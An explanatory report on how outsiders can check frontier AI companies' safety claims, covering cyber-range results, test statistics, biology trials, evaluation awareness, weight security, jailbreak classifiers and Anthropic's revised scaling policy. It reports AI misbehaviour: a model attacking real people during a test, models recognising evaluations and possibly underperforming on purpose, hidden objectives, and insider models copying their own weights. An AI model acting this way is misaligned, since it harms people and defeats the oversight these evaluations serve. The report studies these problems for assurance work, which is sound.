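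In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, and AISI built it without planting a way in. The models had to take control of the research computers by recovering a code derived from the administrator's password.

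GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes put its success rate on this network above 78% with 95% confidence (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78), although showing that a model has a capability doesn't require a rate that high.

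The table compares the second route to "Critical" with the evidence, using the details and caveats from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

| Part of the threshold | Evidence for it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Novel strategies | The models ran experiments, devised new techniques and built their own tools | None of AISI's main caveats concerns this part |
| Hardened target | The network had endpoint protection, signed or encrypted internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators | Nobody was defending it, and AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections |
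| End-to-end | The models started without a login and ended with administrative control | A router error let them reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines |
| Only a high-level goal | They received the objective and nothing else | The objective was narrow |

AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The router error is the best reason to doubt the rating, because it let the models skip a stage of the attack that the threshold's wording seems to include. But the models still had to defeat the defences inside the network, where AISI had not deliberately left any weaknesses. A reasonable expert could accept the rating and ask AISI to repeat the test with the router fixed.

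AISI ran the models with their safeguards off, which is the right choice for a capability threshold because the threshold concerns what a model can do. These tests don't measure how well the safeguards hold in public use.

The resources allowed for each run also affect elicitation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. If AISI had stopped every run at 70 million tokens, at least half would have failed. A company with a smaller testing budget could have reported in good faith that the same model usually couldn't break in.

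### How little a clean result rules out

Suppose testers give a model 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)^100. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3%:

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3%. The true rate could plausibly be 2%, and an attacker who made 200 attempts at that rate would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

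The bound applies only to the prompts, tools, budget and kind of task the testers used. It also holds only if the attempts are independent. If the 100 attempts are ten runs at each of ten tasks, and the model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the testers have only ten independent results. Zero successes in ten gives an upper bound of about 26% on the share of tasks of the same kind that the model can do.

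A model can also fail one hard test and pass another. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the "Elite" challenges, but it later solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Someone who saw only the Elite result might have wrongly concluded that the most difficult attacks were still beyond the model.

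Companies sometimes deal with this uncertainty by treating the model as if it had reached the threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company that does this doesn't need to prove that its model lacks the capability, but someone still has to check whether the extra safeguards are in place.

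### A trial with 153 novices

In biology, a trial with human participants can resemble the threat more closely than a quiz can. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory on tasks that represented steps in a complex virology procedure. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 and 76 to a group that had only the internet.

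Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, but none of those differences was significant either. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

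The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, since more than nine in ten people in each group failed to complete the core tasks. But it is weak evidence that the models gave no help, because only nine people completed the tasks. A standard approximate calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates, so AI could have cut the completion rate to a fifth or nearly tripled it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

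Even a larger trial wouldn't settle whether a model had reached a threshold such as "significantly help". If it showed beyond doubt that AI raised the success rate by a factor of 1.4, someone would still have to decide whether 1.4 was significant. The answer might depend on how many people would try to make a weapon and how much harm each success could do. The existing trial's result also can't show that the models of late 2026 are below such a threshold, because they are far more capable than the models it tested. It has even less bearing on thresholds for expert teams, because the participants were novices.

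### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic has one threshold for existing chemical and biological weapons and a higher threshold for new ones. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain an existing weapon and use it. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold.

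The higher threshold concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A model reaches it if the team could use the model instead to develop, from start to finish, a new weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. In the footnotes, "a small number" means something like hundreds, and "otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

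Anthropic judged in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. No one can test that directly, because it would mean asking a team to develop a weapon. Testers use safer tasks instead, and experts have to judge whether failure at those tasks implies failure at the real one. They also have to compare the team with one in a world where AI stopped improving in 2023. Specialists who remember working without today's models become a less reliable guide for this comparison each year.

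Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. The doubt is reasonable, because a series of models can all fail the hardest tasks for lack of one skill, and their failures give little warning that the next model will have it. A finding of "not crossed" is therefore safest to read as applying to one model on one date.

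A finding also applies to only one version of the threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists changes since the previous report to the higher biology threshold and the AI research threshold. A checker comparing findings across the year has to make sure they were made against the same version.

### "Double the rate of progress"

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks more exact because it contains a number. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress speeds up dramatically, which Anthropic defines as observing or expecting "double the rate of progress" for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research.

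Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic's example starts with a normal year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together they have the effect of a ninefold increase in scale:

3 × 3 = 9

Two such years multiply to give 81:

9 × 9 = 81

A company progressing at double the rate would therefore achieve an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one.

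The calculation is simple, but it depends on an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Suppose Anthropic measures a 40-fold increase over a year. If progress without AI's help would have been sixfold, doubling the rate requires a 36-fold increase (6 × 6), and the company has passed it. If it would have been ninefold, doubling the rate requires an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), and the company is well short. Nobody can observe which estimate is right, because AI did contribute to that year's progress.

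Anthropic adds a second comparison that is measurable in principle. Progress must also be double the fastest rate the company observed over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research. This helps prevent an artificially low estimate of normal progress from triggering the threshold. But someone has to decide when AI's contribution became significant, and because the threshold uses the word "expect", a forecast can meet it before any measurement does.

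Identifying the cause of faster progress also takes judgment. If a company doubles its progress in the same year that it buys far more computing power and hires hundreds of researchers, experts have to estimate how much of the gain came from automation. Asking staff how much faster they work isn't enough. As Anthropic points out, doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, since experiments may still have to wait for computing power.

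A checker can redo the arithmetic and confirm that Anthropic used the same baseline each time. Choosing the baseline requires expert judgment, preferably expressed as a range. If the verdict changes between the low and high ends of that range, as it does between sixfold and ninefold here, the evidence is inconclusive.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it an opportunity to deceive them.)

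A clean result is much weaker evidence when the model often suspects that it is being tested. If a model shows no bad behaviour in 500 tests, the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour is about 0.6%. But if it suspected a test in 96% of them, only 20 show how it behaves without that suspicion. Zero out of 20 gives an upper bound of about 14%, and even that assumes the model mentioned every suspicion in its written reasoning.

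However, a model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness from evaluation invariance, which is how far a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test. Recognising a test would not make a fully invariant model's results misleading.

Anthropic came closer to measuring how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Using tools that read a model's internal states, it found strong signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This doesn't contradict AISI's 96%, which comes from a different test and measures something else. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour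 changed, or in which direction. Running the same scenarios with and without obvious signs of a test could help answer that.

A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens a clean result much more than a bad one. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real.

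Awareness of being tested can also affect ability tests, because a model could hide a skill by failing deliberately. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A checker who receives a clean result should therefore ask how often the model suspected it was being tested and what the testers did about it.

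### The audit gap

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues in five steps that regulators are asking for more than behavioural tests can show.

1. Laws and other governance documents increasingly call for evidence about hidden properties, such as whether a model has concealed objectives.
2. Most of the available evidence comes from observing what models do in tests.
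3. A model that hides an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that has no such objective.
4. Observing behaviour therefore can't verify that a hidden objective is absent.
5. Independent checkers don't routinely get the deeper access to a model that might help.

Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed for the evidence a rule relies on and the access checkers can get. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a model has an ability.

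The first step is the most doubtful because neither Article 55 nor the Code requires proof that a model has no hidden objectives. A company could accept that it can't rule them out and rely on monitoring and restricted access to limit the damage. Seth and Sankarapu also checked only four of their 21 governance documents against the original legal text, although Article 55 was one of the four.

The third step is correct for a model that hides its objective perfectly. A model that hides its objective less well might reveal it once in several hundred tests, so passing many varied, realistic tests can still lower the probability that a model has a hidden objective. How much the probability falls depends on how well the model can hide its objective, which the tests can't establish on their own.

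The fifth step may already be changing in the EU. Seth and Sankarapu assessed what checkers can get from voluntary agreements made in 2024 and 2025. Signatories to the Code promise evaluators access that can include a model's internal activations, and a checker can find out from the Model Report and the evaluators whether a signatory provided that access.

Access to a model's internals could narrow the gap. Seth and Sankarapu propose three kinds of evidence:

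- a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activations;
- activation patching, in which researchers change some of those activations and see whether the behaviour changes;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to see whether the pattern appeared during that training.

In cited research, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at those rates, a probe's flags would be unreliable if deception were rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also flag 999 honest ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged responses would be deceptive. Experts would still have to examine the flagged responses.

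A probe can also miss a kind of deception that its training examples didn't include, so finding no deception does not prove there is none. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that evidence from internals could be as fragile as evidence from behaviour. They want all three kinds of evidence to agree before anyone relies on them. Their suggested pilot would start with a testable claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. That is a sensible start, but the claim is much narrower than the absence of hidden objectives.

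### Proving which test someone ran

Outsiders often have to trust that the company ran the reported test on the model it released. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) proposes a technical way to verify this using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into.

1. The company supplies the model, and the auditor supplies the test program and questions. Neither has to show its material to the other.
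2. The sealed environment runs the test.
3. The hardware signs a record that ties the result to hashes of the model, the program and the questions.
4. Other people can check the signature and compare the hashes with the ones they expected.

The researchers built a prototype and ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, which Meta had made available for download. The method protects the company's weights from theft. It also keeps the auditor's questions secret, so the company can't train its next model on them.

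If the hardware is secure, this makes it possible to check mechanically whether a developer ran a particular test on a particular model. It doesn't show that the test was the right one. An auditor could get a valid signature for a test unrelated to the threat, or for a run with a prompt too poor to bring out what the model could do. The threat model, the choice of tasks, the elicitation and the pass mark would need as much judgment as before.

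The signed record also covers only an exact copy of the tested model. If the company retrains the model even slightly after the audit, the hashes no longer match, and an expert has to decide whether the company needs to repeat the test.

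## Checking safeguards and security

Testers usually measure a model's dangerous abilities with its safeguards off. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company's promises concern the protections around it, and a single protection often needs all three kinds of check.

Suppose a company promises that an alarm will go off whenever someone copies model weights to an unapproved device. A checker can read the settings and logs to see whether the alarm is switched on. To find out whether it works, testers have to try copying a decoy file without setting it off. An expert then has to judge whether the testers were as skilled as the thieves the company should expect.

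### The attacker a company plans for

Under Measure 6.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory defines a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers its security has to stop. These attackers must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the signatory expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later. Insiders include AI models that try to copy their own weights. A model is exempt from all of Commitment 6 if anyone can already download a more capable one.

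The glossary describes the non-state outsider as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. The group already has major attack infrastructure but no access to the company.

A checker can use this definition to judge the size of a penetration test, in which hired attackers try to break in. If "several months" means four, ten people can do 40 person-months of work. Two testers working for two weeks do about one, so their failure to get in is weak evidence that the larger group would fail. Even a test with the same budget may not be enough, because the EUR 1 million leaves out the infrastructure the group already has. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* that an attack costs well-equipped groups much less than the full price of developing it.

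Since the Code came out, AI has also changed what ten people can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy cost $168, so EUR 1 million would pay for several thousand runs. A real company with active defenders would be harder to attack. Even so, an expert now has to decide whether the ten professionals in the definition have such AI tools, and a cautious company would assume that they do.

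### Four security measures

Appendix 4 of the Code lists 25 security objectives and a measure for achieving each. The table shows how the three kinds of check apply to four of these measures.

| Listed measure | Records | Test | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights (4.2) | Compare the registry with storage and backup logs | Put a decoy copy somewhere unlisted and see whether staff find it | Whether the company looks in the places a thief would |
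| Access only for the people and software that need it, with multi-factor authentication (4.3) | Compare the access list with job roles, and look for accounts without a second factor | Start with an ordinary employee's account and try to reach the weights | Who really needs access |
| Hardened interfaces, for example with a limit on how fast data can leave (4.3) | Read the settings and the log of changes to them | Try to send out a large dummy file | How long the expected attacker would wait |
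| Sandboxes that isolate models from other systems (4.4) | Check which models ran in one and what they could connect to | Ask a capable model to get out | Whether the next model will be much better at escaping |

The records have to cover the whole period under review, because a setting that is correct on the day of the inspection could have been wrong the week before.

The speed limit in the third row shows how a measure can pass the first two checks and still be inadequate. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 100 gigabytes a day. The records include the setting, and the test confirms that nothing leaves faster. But a thief who controlled the interface could copy all the weights in 20 days, and the attacker described in the Code has several months. To prevent a full copy within four months, the limit would have to be below about 17 gigabytes a day (2,000 ÷ 120).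 It would also have to cover the combined traffic from all interfaces, because ten interfaces with separate limits of that size could leak the whole model in 12 days.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme that would make covertly stealing a model's weights take days or years instead of minutes or hours. In October 2026, Anthropic reported testing a related prototype on its production systems that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights.

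### When a company uses a different measure

Measure 6.2 lets a company replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but the company has to justify the alternative in its Model Report.

For example, a company might have no registry of weights but scan all its storage every night for copies. The objective is "accountability over all copies", and a scan could achieve it better than a list that staff forget to update. The decoy test works equally well for a registry and a scan. If the scan misses a decoy in a cloud backup, the company can't claim it meets the objective.

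A checklist for Appendix 4 therefore needs three answers for each measure: the company has the listed measure, it has a justified alternative, or it has neither. A rule can settle which answer applies, but an expert has to assess each alternative. If a company replaces ten of the 25 measures, the quick check becomes ten expert reviews. A company with neither the measure nor an alternative isn't always in breach, because companies may phase measures in as their models become more capable.

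Some of the listed measures also have their own exceptions. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights while a model is running, is required only "as appropriate". Independent security reviews are for companies whose "internal expertise is inadequate", and such a company may be the least able to recognise that.

### RAND's five security levels

Companies often describe their security with the five levels from RAND's report, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* summarises by the attackers each can probably stop:

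- **SL1:** amateurs;
- **SL2:** professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort;
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders;
- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions;
- **SL5:** most top-priority operations by the best of those institutions.

The Code's non-state attacker is closest to the syndicates at SL3.

Each level also has a benchmark, which is a list of security measures. To write the benchmarks, RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 methods of attack. It rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. As a starting point, it put each protective measure at the lowest level where attackers could feasibly use the method it guards against. RAND set the ratings by synthesizing expert opinion rather than calculating an average, and the experts disagreed more about the two most capable classes of attacker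 than about the other three. A checker can tick off the measures for SL4, but they are less certain to stop an SL4 attacker than a completed list makes it seem.

Some companies use RAND's security levels without its lists of concrete measures. A footnote in Google DeepMind's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, says that its levels follow RAND's "security goals and principles" rather than the measures. According to a comparison of frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, DeepMind expects those measures to "evolve substantially". That is a fair reason not to commit to a list from 2024, but without a newer one, someone has to judge whether DeepMind's security is "generally aligned" with a level.

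Anthropic mentions security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow on its own. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed that most attackers would find it difficult to steal its protected weights, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), criticised the company for still treating nation-states as out of scope in August. The February claim also excludes sophisticated insiders, but a Security Goal under the Code has to cover insiders, and the glossary's examples include senior managers and industrial spies.

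*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) gives more detailed requirements for the top level, in a first attempt at a written standard for AI data centres. A standard like this would let checkers settle more questions from records, although experts would still have to revise it as attackers improved.

### What a security certificate shows

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To get certified, a company decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks, chooses security controls and explains why it left out any standard controls. An outside auditor then examines documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the system works as described. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

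A certificate is good evidence that the company manages security in an organised way. It doesn't show that ten professionals with several months would fail to steal the weights, because the audit doesn't include an attack of that kind. The certificate might not cover the weights at all if its scope includes the company's customer platform but leaves out its research cluster. A checker should therefore read the scope and the list of controls before relying on the certificate. Measure 7.3 requires a signatory to describe how far its security follows relevant international standards or guidance such as RAND's. A certificate can therefore support a Model Report, but it doesn't prove that the company meets its Security Goal.

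Certification designed for AI companies could involve more testing, depending on who ran it. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security regimes and outlined three for AI. In the government-enforced version, the government conducts independent penetration tests. The industry-led certification relies on vulnerability scans, incident reports and periodic outside audits, and they expect its requirements to be more lenient so that companies will join.

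Auditors also lack an agreed method. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked audit protocols for AI companies and systems among the ten most important tasks in the field, and ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such services. Even so, a shared specification is needed, because without one two auditors could put very different effort into attacking the same company and both report a pass.

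### Filters that were not running

Safeguards against misuse need the same three checks. Measure 5.1 requires them to be "sufficiently robust" under attack. Under Appendix 3.3, a company testing a safeguard must also consider whether it works as planned, whether people have got around it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change.

Anthropic protects its more capable models with classifier guards, AI filters that block dangerous content about subjects such as biological weapons. Its February Risk Report described regular tests in which the company sent identical prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that all three blocked the same content.

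But the filters had been off since May 2025 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant only for internal use had disabled the blocking and the logging. By April 2026, about 50,000 people had generated around 133 million exchanges without the filters. In its August report, Anthropic admitted that the February report had not considered these platforms, and it raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

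The February tests could not have caught this because they covered only three routes to the models. A checker should use network records and access keys to make a separate list of routes, then test each route with a harmless prompt that should trigger the filter.

Anthropic also searched the old conversations for misuse. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 missed very little. Anthropic could estimate how much it missed by mixing in 100 transcripts known to be harmful. If the model flagged only 80 of them, it might also have missed about a fifth of any real misuse.

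### "At least as robust" as the first classifiers

Anthropic promises in its policy that models reaching the lower biology threshold will have classifier guards "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". This is easier to test than "sufficiently robust", because testers can compare the new guards with the initial classifiers.

Someone still has to set that pass mark. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report has separate results for "earlier classifier versions" and pre-release ones, so it isn't obvious which version counts as "initial".

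The 4.4% figure also reflects the attacks of the time. Anthropic warns that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". On the most natural reading of its promise, Anthropic would still be keeping it if today's classifiers let through 10% of today's attacks, as long as the original classifiers would let through at least as many.

A fair comparison would need:

- a working copy of the initial classifiers, protecting the same model as the current ones;
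- the same questions, and the same rule for how much useful detail counts as a successful attack;
- equally skilled attackers with equal time, who develop new attacks against each version;
- similar rates of blocking harmless requests, since a filter that blocks everything is perfectly robust and useless;
- separate results for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions.

Testing with new attacks matters because Anthropic can train its classifiers on the jailbreaks people submit, so replaying old ones would favour the current version. Results for universal jailbreaks need to be reported separately because a low average success rate can hide one method that works nearly every time. Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the most dangerous because it expects someone trying to build a weapon to need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months.

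If both versions let through 4.4% of attacks, testers would also need about 5,200 independent attempts on each to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the new version was less than one percentage point worse.

This check is useful in practice because Anthropic has changed its classifiers repeatedly, partly to reduce costs, and a cheaper filter could be weaker. Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying significant changes.

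Anthropic could already do much of the safeguard testing with the automated jailbreak-finding method behind its October 2026 Roadmap announcement. Anthropic reported that it tested this automated attacker against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, using the same eight questions as the human participants in its bug bounties. The attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

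This result compares two kinds of attacker. To compare the classifiers, Anthropic could run the same system against the original and current versions and publish both success rates. The October update doesn't include those figures, so outsiders can't use it to tell whether Anthropic has kept its promise.

### Why a bug bounty gives one-sided evidence

Anthropic's Risk Report describes the company's jailbreak bounty programme as of February 2026. Approved participants tried to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions, and software assessed the answers. Anthropic paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and smaller amounts for less general ones. The programme had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025.

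A winning entry proves that the classifiers have a weakness, but a month without one is much weaker evidence that they have none. A 1% chance of winning the top prize is worth $450 on average, which may not justify a month's work. As classifiers improve, fewer skilled people may try, so reports could fall even if serious weaknesses remain. Someone who finds a jailbreak might also keep it or sell it elsewhere. Anthropic searches for black markets partly for this reason, but acknowledged that finding no jailbreaks there could mean either that none existed or that it had failed to get into the right places.

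The automated attacker's results confirm that the bounties had not found the strongest attacks. An earlier version of Anthropic's Roadmap had warned that future misuse might come from people more sophisticated than its existing tests could simulate. Mowshowitz concluded from the August Risk Report that AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

Government testers had advantages that bounty participants may lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving them direct access to classifier scores, which helped them refine their attacks. Anthropic also found that working with them over a long period uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. If testers with this much help fail, that is stronger evidence of robustness than an unclaimed prize. If they succeed, an expert has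 to judge whether an attacker without the scores could do the same.

A checker should ask how many hours people spent attacking the safeguards, how skilled they were, how often they succeeded and how quickly the company fixed each weakness. Anthropic had predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of none in more than six months, but it admitted that it had taken longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks it found privately. A checker could calculate these delays mechanically from the dates when Anthropic learned of and fixed each jailbreak.

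Public descriptions often leave out such figures. The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 calls breaking Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", but nobody can check that claim without knowing how many attempts testers made and how many succeeded. In its late 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's framework gave only illustrative examples of safeguards and that xAI's didn't link its safeguards to its thresholds.

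Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, because a full description of a filter's weaknesses would help people exploit them. Summary figures are much safer to publish. A company could report 5,000 attempted attacks, 40 successes and a median repair time of six days without revealing how any of the attacks worked.

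## Commitments that only expert judgment can settle

If a company reports 40 successful attacks out of 5,000 attempts, readers know that its safeguards failed 0.8% of the time. Someone still has to decide whether 0.8% is low enough, and another 5,000 attempts would only make the figure more precise.

### Missing science, vague wording and choices of values

Checkers need experts for three different reasons, and most of the difficult decisions involve all three.

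| Decision | Missing science | Vague wording | Choice of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the risk acceptable? | How likely the harm is, and how bad | The company names no maximum | How much danger the public should bear |
| Is the safety margin wide enough? | How much ability the tests missed | "Appropriate" has no number | Whether a false alarm is worse than a missed danger |
| Is the argument "strong"? | Whether test results predict real use | Nobody has set a standard of proof | How sure to be before going ahead |
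| Is the redaction reasonable? | How much the detail would help an attacker | What counts as "significant" | How to weigh secrecy against the public's need to know |
| Is the benefit worth the risk? | How large the benefit is | Which benefits count | Whether gains for some people justify danger to others |

Sometimes researchers don't yet know a fact that a commitment depends on, such as whether a model could act on its own for days. Companies then have to choose what to assume, and they choose differently. Cohere left autonomy risks out of its framework because it considered the research on them immature, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. OpenAI's framework lists several kinds of autonomy risk despite the same weak science.

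Wording is vague when people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a company kept its promise. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated version of Google's Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google replied that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that it had done more. Google could prevent most such arguments by listing which tests count and how many points make an increase "material".

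Deciding how much harm counts as catastrophic is a value judgment that no experiment can settle, even when the facts and the wording are clear. California's Senate Bill 53 treats an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Alaga and colleagues (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, use 10,000 deaths or $100 billion and admit that the line is "somewhat arbitrary". An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under the first definition but could fall short of the other two.

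Research can fill in missing facts and better drafting can make wording clearer, but a company still has to make a value judgment. It can at least state that judgment. If it promised to accept no more than one chance in 10,000 a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, readers could object to the figure. But all twelve companies in the framework study scored below 25% for defining the maximum risk they would accept.

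### Why Anthropic replaced fixed levels with arguments

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy described levels of dangerous ability and the protections each would require, up to two levels beyond its current models. It also implied that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place in time.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February, kept the existing protections but dropped the implied commitment to pause. It also moved some of the stronger future protections, such as security at RAND's SL4, into its industry-wide recommendations. One of these recommendations is that developers of very capable models give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic now explains its own decisions to proceed in its Risk Reports. Checkers therefore spend more time judging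 an argument and less time comparing protections with a list.

GovAI describes Anthropic's main reason as a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what all leading companies do. If Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also considered it "overly rigid" to specify protections for distant levels in advance.

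Anthropic also argued that the fixed levels gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached one, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

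GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use an escape clause that let it relax its protections if competitors did not have similar ones, which would have given it a reason to play down how much danger its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks, which the reviewers preferred. They also valued that Risk Reports cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

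They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would alarm the public and governments, but they would probably react less if Anthropic admitted to a high risk in a report and still defended the release. They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing more in return. In a comment published with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that companies had "backed away from earlier commitments" to match safety measures to capabilities, though that doesn't show that they were following Anthropic.

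Critics also object that Anthropic now has too much discretion. It sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which GovAI compares to grading its own homework. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, argues that companies that write their own rules will end up with the weakest ones. One piece of evidence is that the separate, thinner framework Anthropic published to comply with Senate Bill 53 defines risk tiers but attaches no binding protections to them.

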